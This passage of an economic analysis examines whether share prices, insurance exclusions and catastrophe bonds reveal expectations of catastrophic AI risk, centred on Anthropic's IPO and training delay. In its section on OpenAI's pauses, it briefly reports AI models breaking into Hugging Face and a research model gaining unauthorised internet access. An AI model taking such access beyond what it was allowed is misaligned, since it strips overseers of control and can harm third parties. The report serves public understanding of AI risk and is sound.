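Private valuations normally use the fully diluted share count, so $1.5 trillion is the right figure to compare with the $965 billion in May. Excluding the new money, Anthropic's value rose about 47% in six months. During that time, three of its researchers warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company filed a prospectus that mentioned existential risk. Buyers may still have taken the warnings seriously, because higher growth expectations can raise a share price even when investors become more worried about risk.

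Press accounts of the weak days after the listing focus on ordinary financial worries. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the debt behind new data centres, a scandal at Nvidia, and the coming change of control in Congress. It calls the prospectus's warning of existential risk a striking admission but does not blame it for the fall in the share price. On the second day, the shares were down more than 10% as a wider sell-off of AI companies spread. ARK Invest, a fund manager known for bets on new technology, bought $90.8 million of the shares. Its founder, Cathie Wood, said "We're climbing a wall of worry", a traders' phrase for prices that rise despite bad news, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

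### Appeals against the sale

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the same non-profit's 2023 statement on extinction risk. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely agree about AI, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible.

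The Center makes three charges:

- Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could escape human control, yet presents its own progress towards it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping promises to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement urges people to reject what it calls Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who also signed it, addressed prospective investors on the day of the listing. He accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction within a decade while boasting to investors that such AI was their "competitive advantage".

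This charge may have made the shares more attractive to some people. An investor who doubts that self-improving AI is dangerous would hear only that Anthropic leads in a technology that could make it extremely profitable. An investor who believes in the danger but sees no use in a boycott would also find little reason to sell. The charge matters most to someone who was buying the shares because they trusted Anthropic to be more careful than its rivals.

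Senator Elizabeth Warren was more concerned about people's savings. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, she wrote to Amodei that someone should examine the dangers more closely before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets". On 18 November she complained that the company had not answered for the possible threat to Americans' retirement savings and the financial system. She called on the SEC to protect investors and on Congress to put safeguards on AI development. Her appeal does not depend on any estimate of p(doom), because a collapse in Anthropic's share price could do the damage she described even if its AI never harmed anyone.

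Two months earlier, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, David Sacks had said the IPO "must be paused" until someone investigated Coxon's claims. By the week of the listing, he was arguing that Anthropic was racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of exploiting fear, and an investigation would have served his purpose whether it found the danger real or exaggerated, so his demand does not show that he had come to share that fear.

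Anthropic's public replies were general and did not address the charge about its pitch to investors. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to this vision. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and said Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure.

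In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) admits that his strategy of making rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices works better if Anthropic leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He does not object to the limited forms of self-improvement that AI companies have used for years, such as having models filter data or speed up calculations. But he says it is dangerous for any company to try to have models build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding.

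It is hard to establish whether any fund declined to buy because of catastrophic risk. Direct Message News names no fund that refused, and the critics of the sale in its article are politicians, campaigners and Sacks. But a fund that stays out of an IPO does not have to say so or explain why. Wei Dai's earlier refusal to invest is public only because he wrote about it.

### The terms of the training delay

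Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Much of the security work protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

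Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also announced that Anthropic would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

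Anyone who had followed Amodei could have expected something like the training delay. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic's directors were also legally free to put safety ahead of profit, and buyers of the shares had accepted that. The share price may therefore already have reflected part of the news.

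In the November essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". An investor who trusts Anthropic and governments to make those choices could therefore believe that his risk estimate of up to 25% is sincere and still use a much lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without really arguing for it.

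### Why the rise in the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November, after the announcement, and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% and the S&P 500 rose 0.64% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)).

That would be an unusually large move for most big companies, but Anthropic's shares had been moving almost as much without any training delay. On the previous trading day, 27 November, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)). Economists who study how news affects a share price first measure how much the price usually moves, typically using many months of trading. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement,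 including the confused opening.

The market was also recovering from a fall. 钛媒体's *美股收评* reports that an index of chip companies gained 2.74% on 30 November, after a poor month, and that Google rose more than 7%. Cloudflare rose 11.0%, the storage maker Seagate 10.6% and Palo Alto Networks 10.2%, according to a list of the day's largest gains on 24/7 Wall St. On the same day, a Morgan Stanley strategist, Wilson, said the correction was over and recommended buying shares. Anthropic's shares could have risen sharply in such a market without any announcement from the company.

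Over the weekend before the announcement, a rumour also spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed it, but traders who believed it on 30 November had a reason to value Anthropic's unreleased models more highly. The rumour would also help to explain the gains of Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against cyberattacks. Anthropic's shares reached their record price of $123.18 on 3 December, while investors were weighing US agencies' view that recent advances did not immediately threaten current cryptography (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)).

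Market commentators also had many factors to discuss that would affect the share price whether or not Anthropic had delayed its training. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, cites analysts, price models and the planned launch of futures on the shares as support for the optimists. Sales by insiders and the end of the lock-up agreements, which stop early shareholders from selling for a set time after an IPO, support the opposite view.

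If the delay postpones all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and investors want a return of 10% a year, the shares should lose about 1.1% of their value, or $13 billion. The loss could be smaller, because existing models continue to earn money, or larger if customers leave for a rival with a better model. An effect of about 1% is impossible to see in a share price that moves by more than 10% in a day.

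Even if the delay did raise the price, investors' reasons would remain unclear. If an accident would halve the share price, and the extra work made one a little over two percentage points less likely, that alone would make up for the 1.1% and investors would gain financially. They might also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Neither reason requires any concern about extinction. With only one event, researchers cannot distinguish these motives, whereas those who study bond yields can at least average over 30 model releases.

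### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI had paused some of its work twice before Anthropic's announcement. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The announcement came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

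OpenAI went further in the second pause, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

| | Length | What stopped | Stated reason |
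|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning | Followed the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Higher standards for security and alignment |

OpenAI's September pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay but interrupted more of its work. It is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because a company that discovers a flaw in its containment has to fix it, if only to avoid lawsuits and a government ban. Managers who considered extinction impossible would probably have done the same. Anthropic's managers had less need to act, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted the decision. OpenAI has no listed shares, so there is no daily price to show how its investors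 reacted.

### Whether the delay was a costly signal

How much the delay reveals about Anthropic's beliefs depends on how much the company gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is a further sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that the transfer of researchers and Anthropic's other steps make the announcement more than just a delay.

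But Anthropic also had commercial reasons for much of this. If its model weights were stolen, rivals would gain its most valuable asset, so any company in its position would want to protect them before training a better model. Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". The delay helped repair Anthropic's reputation for safety, which attracts some customers and job applicants.

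The timing further lowered the financial cost of the delay. Anthropic announced it after collecting $81 billion, so a fall in the share price would not have reduced the money it had raised. Announcing the same terms before the sale would have risked a lower offer price, and buyers would have learned more about the company's priorities. But a fall after the sale would still have done some harm, because Anthropic may need to sell more shares in future and its employees still own a great deal of stock.

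In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay has so little effect probably mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them when the training run starts.

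The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic gives up little by delaying. If better methods make up for most of the lost time, it will end up with a stronger model and lose few customers while it waits. A pause that also stopped research would postpone the danger longer and require a much larger sacrifice, so it would be a far better test of the company's beliefs.

Lifland considers the 14-day waiting period more important than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the group's model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. The group also wants a much longer slowdown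 than Amodei does, because it does not expect researchers to work out within a year or two how to align a superintelligence.

The best reply to the estimate of two to three days is that the precedent set by the delay matters more than its length. Amodei's strategy depends on showing that a leading company can act responsibly and on other companies feeling pressure to copy it. If rivals also delayed training, the combined effect could be much greater than that of a few days' delay. Lifland also sees value in the 14-day waiting period as practice. A company that has delayed a training run once knows which teams to move and what to tell its customers, and its directors will find it easier to propose a longer delay.

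This precedent may not hold when a delay would do more harm to the business, though. Anthropic delayed this model while it had plenty of cash and its products were selling well. If the Center for AI Safety describes the February changes correctly, Anthropic has also dropped its earlier commitments to pause on its own, so nothing obliges it to delay again. A delay that let a competitor overtake it, or one that lasted into a second quarter of disappointing revenue, would be much stronger evidence. The rise in the share price may not reassure directors at other companies, because they can see that the market had other reasons to rise.

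### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). With employees' pledges, matching donations from the company and its Public Benefit Fund, as much as $156 billion could go to charity. By the close on 30 November, the founders' pledged shares had risen to about $144 billion.

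The pledge is evidence against the common suspicion that the founders talk about catastrophe to make themselves richer. They would keep 20 cents of every extra dollar that fear marketing added to the value of their shares. The pledge also weakens their personal incentive to release a dangerous model quickly. But they still have a reason to want a high share price, since it would mean more money for the charities they support.

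The founders' pledge is much weaker evidence that they expect a catastrophe. Each founder would keep shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price, so the pledge need not change how any of them lives. Many billionaires who don't particularly fear AI have promised to give away most of their fortunes. The pledge is also a smaller sacrifice for anyone who really expects AI to make money worthless within a few years, and those are the people whose beliefs it is supposed to prove. How the founders use the money could reveal more, since large, early donations to prevent an AI disaster would fit their warnings better than gifts planned for decades from now.

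## Insurance against AI catastrophe

Insurers have more reason than shareholders to study rare AI disasters, because they pay for the damage and get none of the profits if AI succeeds. Since 2025, dozens of insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and frontier AI companies have found little coverage for very large claims. Insurers are mostly responding to lawsuits and to losses that nobody can estimate. Their caution is not evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

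### One danger seen by shareholders and by an insurer

Suppose an AI company's shares are worth $200 billion in total, and each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster for which it would owe $500 billion. The damage averages $5 billion a year. The shareholders can lose only their $200 billion, so the victims would never receive the other $300 billion, and the shareholders' loss averages $2 billion a year.

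An insurer that promised to pay the whole $500 billion would bear the full expected loss of $5 billion a year. If it charged an annual premium of $6 billion, it would earn $6 billion in an ordinary year and lose $494 billion in the year of the disaster.

| | Shareholders without insurance | Insurer that covers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss from the disaster | $2 billion | $5 billion |
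| Yearly saving if the risk falls to 0.5% | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A new model doubles the company's value and the risk | Gain $200 billion; average yearly loss rises to $8 billion | Gains nothing; average yearly loss rises to $10 billion |

If halving the risk of catastrophe cost $1.5 billion a year, the insurer would insist on it even though the shareholders would refuse to pay. The shareholders stand to gain a lot from the new model, even though it is a terrible deal for the insurer.

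Insurers in other industries pay to reduce the risks they cover. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that car insurers fund safety training, driving monitors and research into better headlights because they keep the money they save on claims.

But the shareholders in the example would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because they would pay $6 billion a year to avoid an average loss of $2 billion. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay the damages a court might award, which leaves it with too little reason to prevent the harm. Anthropic's shares are worth over $1 trillion, so its owners have more to lose than those in the example. However, a disaster that large would probably destroy much of the shares' value before any court ruled.

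An insurer's incentive is also limited by the maximum its policy pays. If that maximum is $300 million, the same disaster costs the insurer an average of $3 million a year, whether the damage is $1 billion or $500 billion.

### The prospectus's warning about insurers' capacity

Anthropic told buyers of its shares that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reported. Capacity is the amount of risk that insurers can take on with the capital they have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers might also lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient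 coverage".

The warning is plausible even for disasters far short of extinction. Hurricane Katrina, the most expensive single event for insurers, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money. A $500 billion claim would use up most of the capital held by the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They have somewhat over $700 billion, and they need it for storms and earthquakes too.

Anthropic could not easily pay such a claim itself. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, and the share sale added $81 billion. Even if it had spent nothing since, it would have had less than half the amount claimed. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has also promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain losses, and that the cost of insuring its directors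 against lawsuits is rising.

### Which AI losses insurers now exclude

Insurers wrote most of their standard business policies before generative AI became common. Because these policies don't mention AI, they generally cover the losses it causes. The industry calls this "silent AI" cover, and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how insurers are ending it.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims. The Decoder reports in *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that AIG told Illinois regulators such claims would probably increase. WR Berkley proposed the broadest exclusion, which removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI and applies to policies that protect directors, professionals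 and the managers of benefit plans. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity also filed exclusions, and that Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published its own.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). By July insurers had won approvals in all 50 states (LaPorte, 2026, *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*). Approval allows insurers to add exclusions but doesn't require them to, and CSIS says exclusions may become the norm when businesses next renew their policies.

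The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD, gives typical examples of what can go wrong: biased hiring, a wrong diagnosis, or a chatbot that gives customers false information. Fenwick warns that because insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, a business may discover after a loss that none of its policies covers it.

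Some specialist insurers do cover AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, but only after evaluating the tool, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before it will cover them. These insurers are studying the risk much as the numerical example predicts. But CSIS finds that their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so they are studying the ordinary failures of AI products.

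### How much cover frontier AI companies have

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks in October 2025. In the Financial Times' *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Even $300 million is 0.06% of the liability in the example.

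Anthropic paid part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds because its insurance did not cover the full amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future claims. Shareholders would then in effect be insuring the companies without receiving a premium.

So far investors could easily afford this, since the settlement equalled less than 5% of the $32 billion that, according to Semafor, Anthropic had raised by then. Investors who expected a $500 billion claim would have had good reason to ask for better insurance before contributing more, but no report describes any of them doing so. They may have thought such a claim very unlikely, known that no insurer would sell the cover, or been content to let the victims bear whatever the company could not pay.

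### Whether the exclusions show that insurers fear a catastrophe

Insurers often exclude losses they consider unlikely. Home insurance, for example, normally excludes war and nuclear accidents. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism because they could not estimate the risk, and they resumed once Congress agreed to share the largest losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar guarantee for AI.

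Insurers have long judged new risks by nine criteria. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, in which generative AI clearly failed three of them: insurers do not know how large the biggest loss could be, how often losses will occur, or how their customers are using AI. None of these failures implies that a catastrophe is probable. An insurer could at least calculate a premium if it were confident that the yearly risk was 1%, but not if it thought the risk could be anywhere between 0.01% and 5%.

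Lawsuits over generative AI explain much of the rest. Their number in the United States grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS takes from Testudo, a specialist AI insurer. Several insurers filed their exclusions before the break-ins and staff warnings of 2026, so those events cannot have prompted the first withdrawals.

Insurers do worry about one kind of catastrophe, in which the same fault harms thousands of their customers at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, will pay about 100 claims a year if the claims are independent, and almost never more than 130. If every customer relies on the same AI model and the claims come only when that model fails, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but only a very large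 insurer would survive a $10 billion loss.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An expert quoted in Insurance Times expects AI to make such risks more common by helping attackers find flaws in software that many companies use.

This fear is of a disaster that people survive and that leads to large insurance claims. An insurer that was certain of extinction would gain nothing by excluding it from its policies, because nobody would be left to claim. Insurers, whose business is estimating their own losses, therefore resemble investors who act only on the part of the risk that would cost them money.

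Life insurance would be a better place to look for signs that insurers believe Amodei's range. A civilization-scale catastrophe that left survivors could produce millions of claims at once, so life insurers would have to raise prices or limit cover in advance. The exclusions of 2025 and 2026 apply to business liability, not life policies.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers that cannot cover the losses from a disaster alone sometimes pass the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The investors receive high interest, but if a defined disaster occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage.

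AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies issue catastrophe bonds. Companies that scored better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less interest. Because the index would need audits and published risk data, investors could also judge the danger themselves.

It is hard to define which event should trigger a payout. If the payout depends on a court's award of damages, victims may wait years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but the payout might not match the actual harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but it makes each company's safety matter less.

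The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Buyers of catastrophe bonds demand much more than their expected loss, especially for unfamiliar risks, so the companies would pay 10% to 14%. Five companies paying $10 million each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million, which is at most a thousandth of the $500 billion in the example. According to AI Frontiers, however, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

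Outsiders could use a bond's price to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but only roughly. Under the proposal's formula, a bond paying 12% implies an expected loss of 4% a year if investors want a small reward for uncertainty and about 1.7% if they want a large one. They might want an even larger reward because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to crash, so the bond would lose its value when many of its owners were losing money elsewhere.

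AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than companies and regulators had assumed. But investors could just as well refuse to buy them because they disliked the bonds' definition of a disaster or already owned too many AI shares.

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a similar bond whose yield would depend on an AI system's expected impact and how predictably it behaves. They focus on current AI and set aside existential threats.

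Nobody appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond yet. The closest existing product is the cyber bond, which covers cyberattacks. In July, the investment manager Man Group said that existing cyber bonds could withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's Mythos model (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). However, nobody issued a new cyber bond of the usual type for large investors between January and early September 2026. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributes this to general insurance market conditions and describes AI risk as a future factor.

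### Why extinction would not show in the price

A one-year catastrophe bond might cost $100 and have a 2% chance of being wiped out by a survivable AI disaster. Ignoring ordinary interest, it would have to pay $102.04 if no disaster occurred for buyers to break even on average. A safe government bond would have to pay only $100, so the extra $2.04 reflects the risk of the disaster.

If there is also a 1% chance of extinction, the promised payment must be $101.01 on the government bond and $103.09 on the catastrophe bond, because neither bond is worth anything to investors if everyone dies. The difference between the payments grows by only four cents, to $2.08. Both payments rise by about a dollar, but inflation and growth forecasts easily hide such a small change in general interest rates. The company issuing the catastrophe bond would not pay extra for protection against extinction either,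 because it could not use the money.

The bond's price could still reflect fear of a gradual catastrophe, because smaller disasters would come first, while investors still needed their money. Cowen's put options could pay off for the same reason.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer and require every AI developer to pay it a fee in advance, based on the risk, including the risk of extinction. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. Leaders' estimates would then cost their companies money, which they don't at present.

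A fee equal to the expected harm, with each life valued at $10 million, would be $3.4 billion a year even for a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing everyone in the United States. At the lower reading of Musk's answer to Cruz, about 1.05% a year, the fee would be about $36 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces. No company could pay that, so a government that accepted his estimate and charged the full fee would effectively ban the technology.
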